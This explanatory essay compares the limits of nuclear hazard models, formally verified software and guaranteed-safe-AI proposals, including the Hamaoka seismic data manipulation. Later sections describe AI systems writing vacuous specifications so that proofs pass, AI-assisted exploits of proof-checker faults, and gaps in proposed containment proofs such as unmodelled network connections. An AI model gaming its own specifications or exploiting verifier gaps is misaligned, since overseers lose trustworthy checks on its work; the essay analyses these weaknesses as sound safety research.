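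The tsunami stayed below the assumed height by 60 centimetres at Onagawa and by 30 centimetres at Tokai Daini. At Fukushima Daini the wave was almost 4 metres above the assumed height, and the plant survived because of luck and equipment that did not depend on the wave staying below that height. Four plants are too few to show how often a plant would be saved in that way.

### The cliff-edge effect

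Shaking also exceeded the design values at Daiichi. Instruments under Unit 2 recorded a peak acceleration of 550 gal, 26 percent above the design value of 438 gal and the largest excess at the plant. A gal is one centimetre per second squared, and gravity is about 980 gal.

TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the opposite coast, had earlier been shaken much further beyond its design values. In July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake shook Unit 1 at 680 gal, 2.5 times its design value of 273, and Unit 2 at 606 gal, 3.6 times its design value of 167. The running reactors shut down as intended. A transformer caught fire and a small amount of radioactive water leaked, but inspectors found no major damage to the safety systems. No reactor restarted until 2009.

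Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is better evidence than Daiichi that plants can tolerate such shaking. Workers at Daiichi had not finished looking for earthquake damage when the tsunami arrived, and water and radioactivity later kept them out of some areas.

Engineers build in large margins against shaking. They keep calculated stresses well below the point of failure and assume pessimistic material strengths, and steel usually bends before it breaks. Analysts describe the result with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a component fails at a given acceleration *a*:

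P(failure | *a*) = Φ(ln(*a*/*c*)/β)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, *c* is the acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing, and β measures the uncertainty. If *c* is three times the design value and β is 0.4, the component has a 0.3 percent chance of failing at the design value, a 1.5 percent chance at 26 percent above it, and a 32 percent chance at 2.5 times the design value. The risk grows quickly, but no small increase in shaking takes the component from safe to failed.

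For a generator in a basement with an unsealed entrance, the corresponding curve is close to a step. The chance of failure from flooding is almost zero until the water reaches the entrance and almost one soon afterwards. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which slightly exceeding a threshold suddenly makes the outcome much worse.

At Daiichi the wave was 30 percent higher than the ground around Units 1 to 4, and the shaking exceeded the design basis by a similar proportion. Water entered the lower levels of the buildings through doorways, the generators' air intakes, equipment hatches, and openings for cables and pipes. Different kinds of equipment meant to back each other up failed within minutes because they all depended on the same ground staying dry.

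The position of the cliff edge depends on the plant's layout as well as the sea. Sealing a door or moving a generator uphill raises the water level at which equipment fails. Earthquake shaking can also have cliff edges. It cut every grid connection at Daiichi, Tokai Daini and Higashidori, but all three plants had emergency generators for that loss, and the generators worked before the tsunami arrived.

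### What regulators changed

According to the IAEA, a reactor needs three basic safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, and containing radioactive material. Defence in depth, the usual international scheme, protects these functions with five layers, whose aims are to prevent faults, control them, manage design-basis accidents, limit severe accidents, and protect people outside the plant. The flood at Daiichi disabled equipment in several layers at once. Regulators responded by revising the assumed hazards and adding protection for cases in which the assumptions are wrong.

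| | Revises the assumed hazard | Works when the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Larger design earthquakes and tsunamis | Watertight doors, mobile power and pumps, backup facility |
| Europe | Hazards reassessed for events as rare as once in 10,000 years | Measures against cliff edges, mobile equipment |
| United States | New flood and earthquake evaluations | Portable pumps and generators, supplies from outside the plant |

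Japan's new rules took effect in July 2013, and existing reactors have to meet them before restarting. Operators must assume a tsunami larger than any on record at their site and keep it off the plant grounds, usually with a wall. They must also fit watertight doors in case water gets past the wall. For severe accidents, they need mobile generators and pumps and a separate facility from which staff can cool the reactors if the main control room is lost.

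The European Union began "stress tests" of its plants in 2011, and Switzerland and Ukraine took part. Operators calculated how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before the plant reached a cliff edge. They then assumed that all power or all cooling water was lost, however unlikely that was, and calculated how long it would take for the fuel to be damaged. This second calculation doesn't use a hazard curve, so a mistake in estimating flood or earthquake hazards cannot invalidate it. In 2012 the European Commission reported that more than a third of the 145 reactors did not meet the standard of using a 10,000-year period to calculate hazards.

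In March 2012, the US regulator, the NRC, ordered plants to prepare a three-stage response to a loss of power and cooling. A plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally on deliveries from two national depots. The NRC also had every site recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with current methods. At most sites, at least one type of flood turned out to be worse than the design basis.

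The two types of measure respond differently to an error in the hazard model. The frequency of core damage from floods is roughly:

F = H × q

H is the yearly frequency of floods that get past the main defences, and *q* is the probability that the remaining layers then fail. A designer who trusted the capped model of the tsunami hazard would protect against a 10,000-year wave of at most 3.5 metres offshore. If the joint-rupture model is right, waves exceed that height more than once in 1,000 years, so H is over ten times the intended value. A backup with *q* equal to 0.1 cuts F by a factor of ten under either model, provided the larger flood does not make the backup more likely to fail.

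### Assumptions behind the extra layers

That condition is demanding. A portable generator is useful only if it survives the event and workers can move, connect and refuel it before the nuclear fuel overheats. At Daiichi, debris and aftershocks slowed this work. Watertight doors protect a room only if someone has closed them and the water stays below a certain depth. Estimates of how long a plant can last without power depend on battery life and the heat left in the fuel.

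NRC staff had proposed a rule that would have required US plants to take account of the recalculated floods and earthquakes when protecting their portable equipment. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Plants must therefore protect the equipment reasonably well against hazards as severe as those in the original design basis, and the NRC considers anything beyond that site by site. Supporters saw no need for a blanket rule when the NRC was already examining each site. The dissenters objected that equipment intended for events beyond the design basis could be lost in such an event.

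The dissenters had the stronger argument on the logic of defence in depth. If a flood higher than the design basis can destroy both the main generators and their portable replacements, the replacements add little protection against floods. They would still help after an internal fire or a long grid failure, and some plants may store them well above the required level.

Every layer of protection depends on assumptions, but that does not justify relying only on a better seawall. A seawall depends on a correct prediction of the wave, while a generator on a distant hill depends on a passable road and a trained crew. One mistake is less likely to defeat both, as long as engineers do not use the same faulty estimate to set the wall's height and assess the road's safety.

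### The Hamaoka data

Japan's 2013 rules also rely on operators to calculate the new design values honestly. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, lies in the area where seismologists expect a very large Nankai Trough earthquake. The company shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. In September 2023 the Nuclear Regulation Authority accepted the company's estimate of 1,200 gal for the strongest shaking, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the regulator that the company might have used different data from those it had presented.

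The disputed data came from computer simulations of shaking at the site. Part of the calculation is random, so the same fault produces a different wave on each run. Chubu Electric told reviewers in January 2019 that for each case it would generate 20 waves, average them and adopt the wave closest to the average as representative, according to *報告の概要* (2026), the summary of its report to the authorities.

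The summary also describes two other methods that staff actually used. From 2012 at the latest, they generated many sets of 20 waves and chose the set whose representative wave they preferred. From 2018 they also chose a wave that was not the closest to the average, then picked 19 others that made it the closest. This began after the regulator told the company to consider a nearby fault and to assume that earthquakes could start at a depth of 5 kilometres instead of 8. The first method no longer produced a suitable wave, so staff searched all the waves from multiple sets, for example 2,000 waves from 100 sets, for ones that stayed within the plant's main design curve.

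A large pool makes this easy. Suppose that only 1 in 100 simulated waves stays within the curve. In an honestly chosen set of 20, the wave closest to the average would almost certainly exceed the curve, but a pool of 2,000 would contain about 20 waves that stayed within it. A reviewer who checked a finished set made up of those 20 would find that the representative really was the closest to their average. The arithmetic would be correct, but the claim about how the 20 waves were chosen would be false.

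An outside committee confirmed the manipulation in September 2026. It found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 assessments, as reported in Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge, according to 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

The committee linked the misconduct to pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that management dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the president and chairman resigned, though the committee did not link either directly to the manipulation. The company withdrew its applications but intends to reapply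 after reforms.

It is less clear how far the manipulation understated the danger. As of its March summary, Chubu Electric had not established how the manipulation affected the choice of representative waves. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, guesses that staff wanted to avoid greatly exceeding the existing value of 1,200 gal. The company's account of searching for waves within the design curve supports this. Kamisawa explains that the 1,200 gal value came from a separate method, which estimates shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. That value could still prove adequate, but the simulations should have shown whether a modelled earthquake would exceed it, and the manipulated selection of waves made them useless for that purpose.

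The design ground motion is also the starting point for the earthquake design of the plant's facilities. If it is too low, the main equipment and its backups can have the same weakness, however many layers of protection there are.

The regulator did not find the manipulation during more than eight years of review meetings. In November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked it to run its own simulations in future. *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), in the party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, reports his argument that Chubu Electric staff had feared such a cross-check more than anything else. The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, refused but said the regulator was considering requiring operators to keep important data traceable.

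Traceable records would show how many waves an operator had generated before choosing 20, but only if the operator kept them intact. In July the regulator's secretariat said that Chubu Electric had overwritten data after the investigation began, and Yamanaka suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Independent simulations would not have needed the company's records of past runs. If staff had picked unusually weak waves, a fresh sample from the same fault model would probably have exposed the difference in many of the 225 cases. The regulator would still have to check the fault model itself against evidence about the ground, because the fresh sample would reproduce any error in the model.

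## Verified software that failed outside its proof's assumptions

A nuclear operator supports its safety claims with calculations, tests and margins. Software developers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements for every possible input. Researchers who searched several of these verified programs for faults found very few in the parts the proofs covered, and many more in the code, requirements and tools that the proofs depended on but did not cover.

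### What a proof is about

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, define a proof about software as a mechanised, logically sound argument that a formal model has a certain property. The model describes mathematically how the system behaves, and the property comes from a specification in which developers state precisely what the program must do.

A routine can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number, then reading the rest and replacing the stored number whenever it reads a larger one. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. After the routine has read one number, the stored number is the largest so far. If this is true after *k* numbers, it is also true after *k* + 1, because the routine keeps the larger of the stored number and the new one. It is therefore true at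 the end of the list.

This argument covers lists of any length, which testing cannot do. It assumes that the list contains at least one number and that no other process changes the list while the routine runs. Suppose the list is 5, 3, 7, and another process changes the 5 to a 9 just after the routine has read it. The routine returns 7, which is no longer the largest number. The proof is still valid, because its model contains no other process. The 2002 tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi had a similar weakness, since engineers calculated it carefully from a set of earthquakes that did not include one like the 2011 earthquake.

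Proofs about real programs need many more assumptions. The compiler must translate the code correctly, the processor must behave as its manual describes, and neighbouring code must supply inputs in the expected form. Murray and van Oorschot point out that an observation can show that the model does not match the real system, but it cannot refute a sound proof.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when a machine crashes or a message is lost. The protocols for this are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They reviewed the code and tested it with duplicated network packets, incomplete disk writes and spurious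 errors from the operating system. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
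| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Most came from false assumptions about the program's environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, for example, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. One Verdi crash occurred in code generated from the verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of a type of working memory that the proof did not model.

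For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers found none in the verified systems' protocols, which suggests that the proofs worked. They decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems were far larger, had many more users and were searched for bugs in a different way.

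Protocol bugs made up only about 2 percent of the sample. Bugs in data storage and management tools made up 70 percent, and the verified prototypes lacked many of these features. Proving the protocol correct would therefore have prevented some of the subtlest bugs in the unverified systems, but not most of the reported ones.

### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can break a program whose source code is correct. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with a single correct meaning. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

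"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for much of its translation process.

Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified first stage, the front end. Two other bugs arose because its model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on one instruction. That instruction has only 16 bits for a number, so the number must be between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain caught the error, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

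The middle stage of a compiler rewrites programs to make them run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the proof, because they designed Csmith mainly to find such bugs. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the 325 bugs to CompCert, but the totals are harder to compare because Yang's team concentrated its testing on GCC and LLVM. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of the front-end code where the team had found errors.

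### Stated and unstated assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Murray and van Oorschot quote an estimate that its proof relieves reviewers of checking 7,500 lines of C code. On some processors the proof also extends to the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still have to trust:

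| Assumption | Details |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The kernel starts in a correct state | About 1,200 lines of start-up code are outside the current proof |
| The hardware works as modelled | Nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | This also depends on the assembly code |
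| Devices do not overwrite the kernel | Some devices write to memory directly, so their drivers need verification too |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | The developers proved conditions for this, but the proof checker cannot tell whether they included them all |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | The developers know this is false, since the proof does not cover timing |

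The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak. That proof holds only for the channels in the model. seL4's developers see the list of assumptions as an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. Murray and van Oorschot accept this argument but compare such lists to the fine print in an insurance policy. In February 2018, they found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

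A published list of assumptions can also be incomplete. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, researchers finished a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned that a faulty adaptation to a new processor could create a leak through a part of the hardware that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which they had already verified seL4. Their model lacked one piece of the processor's internal state because the kernel did not use it. The researchers later used a more detailed processor model to look for similar gaps.

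Separate proofs can also miss what happens when two parts work together. One part of WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, sets up encryption keys, and another uses them to encrypt data. Researchers had proved each part secure, but nobody had proved the combination secure, and in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a serious weakness in it. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, published that year, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the weakness had survived for so long despite a formal proof. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to reveal it. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways, which makes it hard to divide into parts for separate proofs.

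### AI-written code

In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct. They used Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, described the result as "Not tested. Proved." One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

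The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer then tested lean-zip with an AI agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one fault in the part that reads archive files, which no theorem covered, and a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on.

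The clean test result for the verified code is weaker evidence for its theorems than CompCert's result was for its proof, because the tests mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design already prevents many memory errors in ordinary code. The compression theorem would hold even for two routines that returned the data unchanged, so users also need lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the compression format.

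An AI system that writes both a program and its specification can make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a routine meant to find the largest number in a list. The specification accepts any result that is not negative, so a routine that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports several solutions that passed because their specifications were weak. The researchers found the errors by running test cases from an outside website.

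Models can also write a specification that looks reasonable but is subtly wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task with pairs of numbers that must have no common factor above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In another task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and wrote a specification that rejected correct solutions. These are selected failures, so they do not show how common such errors are.

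*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them a requirement and a faulty program. A specification that matched the requirement should have made the program fail verification. Stronger models wrote more specifications that led to failed proofs, but this did not directly mean that more specifications matched the requirement, because many programs failed for other reasons, such as an incorrect specification. Neither a pass nor a failure therefore shows that a specification expresses what its author wanted.

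Experts make mistakes in specifications too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specification and proof code, and included a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step.

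In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) defended the approach on behalf of libcrux's developers. He wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The expanded version of Kobeissi's paper disputes this. Bhargavan also reported that in nine years the developers of HACL*, an older library, twice found errors in their specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. That code has about 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

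### Faults in the proof checker

seL4's developers consider it very unlikely that their proof checker has accepted a false proof. They use a different checker from Lean, whose developers fixed several faults of this kind in 2026. The faults were in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof. Lean (2026) announced a fix on 22 July for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A specially written program could use it to get any theorem accepted, including a false one.

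A second fault came to light days later, after Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' account that they released a fix one hour after receiving the report.

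An independent checker called nanoda did not share this fault. But Lean's release notes warn that one proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and an unrelated fault in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated. Later that year, both programs accepted another bogus proof, according to Lean. A second checker is useful, but it does not provide fully independent protection if it can make the same mistake as the first.

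Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside Lean's kernel. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition and compiled code gave different answers. The security company's researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. A careful reviewer could have spotted the problem by having Lean list the axioms behind the proof, which included an extra one that relied on the compiler.

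Honest developers are unlikely to trigger such faults. Fonseca and colleagues noted in 2017 that a verifier's correctness matters more when the programmer is an adversary. An AI system that tries many ways to get a proof accepted might find the same faults without anyone intending it to.

### What proof removes and what it leaves

Bhargavan argues that verification can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The results for CompCert and the distributed protocols support him. Fonseca and colleagues explain that the method works because a verified component can violate its proved property only if the code contains an error and the specification or verifier has a fault that hides it.

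Suppose that 1 routine in 100 contains an error and that 1 specification in 100 has a gap that would hide it. If the two mistakes are independent, about 1 verified routine in 10,000 is wrong. If the same misunderstanding causes both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Such shared misunderstandings are a particular concern when one AI model writes both the code and the specification.

Kobeissi stresses what the proofs leave out, and calls the gap between what developers claim and what they have verified "verification theatre". The evidence also supports this criticism. A correct protocol does not help someone who loses data through Verdi's snapshot bug. How much a proof reduces a system's overall failures depends on how many of them would have come from the part it covers.

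Developers can test some of the remaining assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, mostly by testing the connecting code separately. They also tested IronFleet's specification by randomly changing the program until a version passed verification without protecting against duplicate requests. This took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. The same technique would quickly expose a specification that accepts 0 as the largest number in any list.

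Such tests are less useful against assumptions that nobody has noticed, such as the missing processor state in seL4's model. They would also be harder to run on an AI system's world model, which has to describe people and physical surroundings as well as computers. Some researchers have proposed estimating the probability that a proof's assumptions match reality. Murray and van Oorschot doubt this is workable without large amounts of data to check the estimates against.

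## Guaranteed safe AI and what its proofs would cover

Guaranteed safe AI would extend the methods of software verification to an AI system's effects on people and their surroundings. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this name to a family of existing proposals and defined what the proposals have in common. They describe an approach rather than a working system. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI, because it can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

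### World model, specification and verifier

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. To check an AI system against it, engineers also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, they could prove that a controller never opens a valve more than halfway, but not that the tank behind it never overflows. The verifier then proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

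Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition:

World model m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Safety specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

Verifier V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

S, A and O are the sets of possible world states, actions and observations. Δ denotes the probability distributions over a set, and 𝒫 denotes all subsets of a set. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions, Π contains all policies, and M contains all world models. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates that value, sometimes only as a range. The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result V(π, m) lies within a permissible set, for example below one in a million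 per year.

The verifier doesn't have to produce a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 and consider levels 8 and above strong enough. At level 8, the verifier searches for failures and calculates how much it has left unsearched. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 it adds a proof short enough for people to read.

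### Following a DNA order

Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, an AI "bioengineering agent" that has to verify a DNA sequence before a laboratory makes it. Suppose the agent proposes a sequence for a gene therapy.

The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. For this sequence, it puts the probability that the product could contribute to a pathogen or a toxin between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The safety specification sets the limit at 10⁻⁶. Someone has to choose that limit and decide what counts as harm, ideally through collective deliberation. The verifier proves that the highest probability in the range is below the limit and issues a certificate. The synthesis machine checks the certificate and makes the sequence. Without a valid certificate, it does not make the sequence, even if the sequence is harmless.

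Because the proof is about the proposed action, nobody has to understand how the agent came up with that action. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple compared this to handling uranium. He described engineers putting an unsafe AI system in a containment vessel and letting out only products that come with a proof.

Suppose the sequence is harmless by itself but dangerous once someone joins it to a fragment from another laboratory. If the world model represents only one order at a time, the verifier will approve both fragments, and both certificates will be correct. TEPCO's core damage estimates had a similar gap because its analysts treated each reactor separately.

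### What the world model has to include

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects conservatively, allowing for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model in which a car always stops within 40 metres over-approximates if the real stopping distance is 25 to 35 metres, but it is unsafe on an icy road where the car needs 60 metres.

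The model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. For example, a model for the DNA machine can ignore the weather. The model should also represent where it applies and how uncertain it is, and engineers should be able to audit or monitor it while the system runs.

These requirements are sensible, but the word "relevant" makes them hard to meet. Engineers can safely leave out an effect only if they know it cannot matter, a problem risk analysts call completeness uncertainty. The formal definition does not contain this requirement, so a reactor controller could satisfy it with a world model that leaves out the sea.

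Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
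| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems in well-understood surroundings. For an economy or an ecosystem, they would probably need machine learning. Language models could write the world model as a readable program. Another option is Bayesian inference, which starts with many candidate theories and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Exact Bayesian inference normally takes far too much computation, so researchers rely on approximations.

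Learned models can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations even if they predict well in ordinary conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. A model that ruled out large tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi would have made correct predictions every day for the four decades before 2011.

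### The appeal to physical law

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) seeks a firmer basis for safety in mathematics and physics. It argues that an AI system, however intelligent, cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that by "proof" he meant that the laws of physics would make harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

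Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would not run programs without one. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesis machines and other dangerous equipment would check each action against a formal rule before allowing it. AI systems would write the code and the proofs, while people would write the specifications with AI help. Tegmark and Omohundro believe such checks could stop a terrorist group at every stage of an attack with an engineered virus, from designing the virus to spreading it by drone.

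They also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. The argument is sound for a fully described computer with a finite number of states. It is weaker for a machine in the physical world, where a proof may be missing only because the description leaves out too many facts to settle the question. Even when a proof exists, it protects people only if the description is true.

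The laws of physics don't rule out a lock opening without its key in the way they rule out any object travelling faster than light. A proof about a lock also needs a description of its parts, and the real lock has to match that description. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap between the description and the real system among their open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but that someone still has to bound the error in that approximation.

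An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those limits. Their answer is convincing, but they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

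The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi failed for this kind of reason, since engineers could not determine from the physics of waves how large an earthquake to assume.

### A proved bound of one in a billion

Suppose a verifier proves that, in its world model, an AI controller causes serious harm with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per year. The designers think there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits a relevant effect. If *h* is the yearly probability of harm in that case, the model-uncertainty formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg gives:

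P(harm) ≤ 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + *h* × 0.01

| Yearly probability of harm if the model omits an effect (*h*) | Upper limit on the total | Share due to the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.999% |

The proof limits the first term but not *h*, so the second term dominates unless the controller would be extremely safe even with a faulty model. If *h* is 1 in 100, the total is 100,000 times the proved bound. Reducing the proved bound to zero would lower that total by only 0.001 percent, while halving the chance of an omission would halve it. To reduce the total to 2 × 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to be 99.99999 percent sure that the model omits nothing relevant.

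Both the 1 percent and *h* are judgements, and an omitted effect may turn out to be harmless. But *h* could be high for a capable AI system, because the system searches for plans that score well in its model. If the model wrongly treats a dangerous shortcut as safe, the search may settle on that shortcut. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a specification can stop reflecting what people want once a system optimises for it.

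Every controller that uses the model has the same omission. If 1,000 of them run with *h* at 1 in 100, there is a 99 percent chance of practically no accidents and a 1 percent chance of about ten serious accidents a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simpler calculation for a limited number of steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this minimum is 99.6 percent for an hour, 92 percent for a day and 7.5 percent for 30 days.

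"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps if the surroundings change slowly and someone keeps the model of them up to date. But if the model left out an effect from the start, verifying again won't reveal the omission, because the system will pass against the same faulty model every time.

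### Preparing for a wrong model

Engineers can verify that a policy meets the specification in every one of a set of world models, without having to decide how likely each model is. In the tsunami comparison, an analyst who had to satisfy both hazard models would use the joint-rupture model's higher probability instead of a weighted average.

Using a set of models protects people only if the set includes the real situation or something at least as bad. The equivalent for a reactor is designing for the worst result from many hazard models. The Japanese civil engineers' parametric study took a similar approach, but all its simulations used the same limit on earthquake size. A hundred world models built by the same team could likewise all omit the same thing.

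Worst-case bounds go further and assign no probabilities to whatever is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose specifying a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of those behaviours. A self-driving car's model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof would not cover a pedestrian who runs faster than that, but if the designers allow for every conceivable movement, the car may never be able to drive at all.

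The same method can be applied to the AI system itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers every action the AI system can express through its interface, regardless of its training or goals. The proof depends on an explicit assumption that the modelled events match the real effects outside the computer. For example, if the machine has a network connection missing from the model, the proof does not cover messages sent through it.

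The European stress tests are the equivalent for reactors. Operators assumed a total loss of power, whatever the cause, but the test results still depended on correct figures for the batteries and the fuel.

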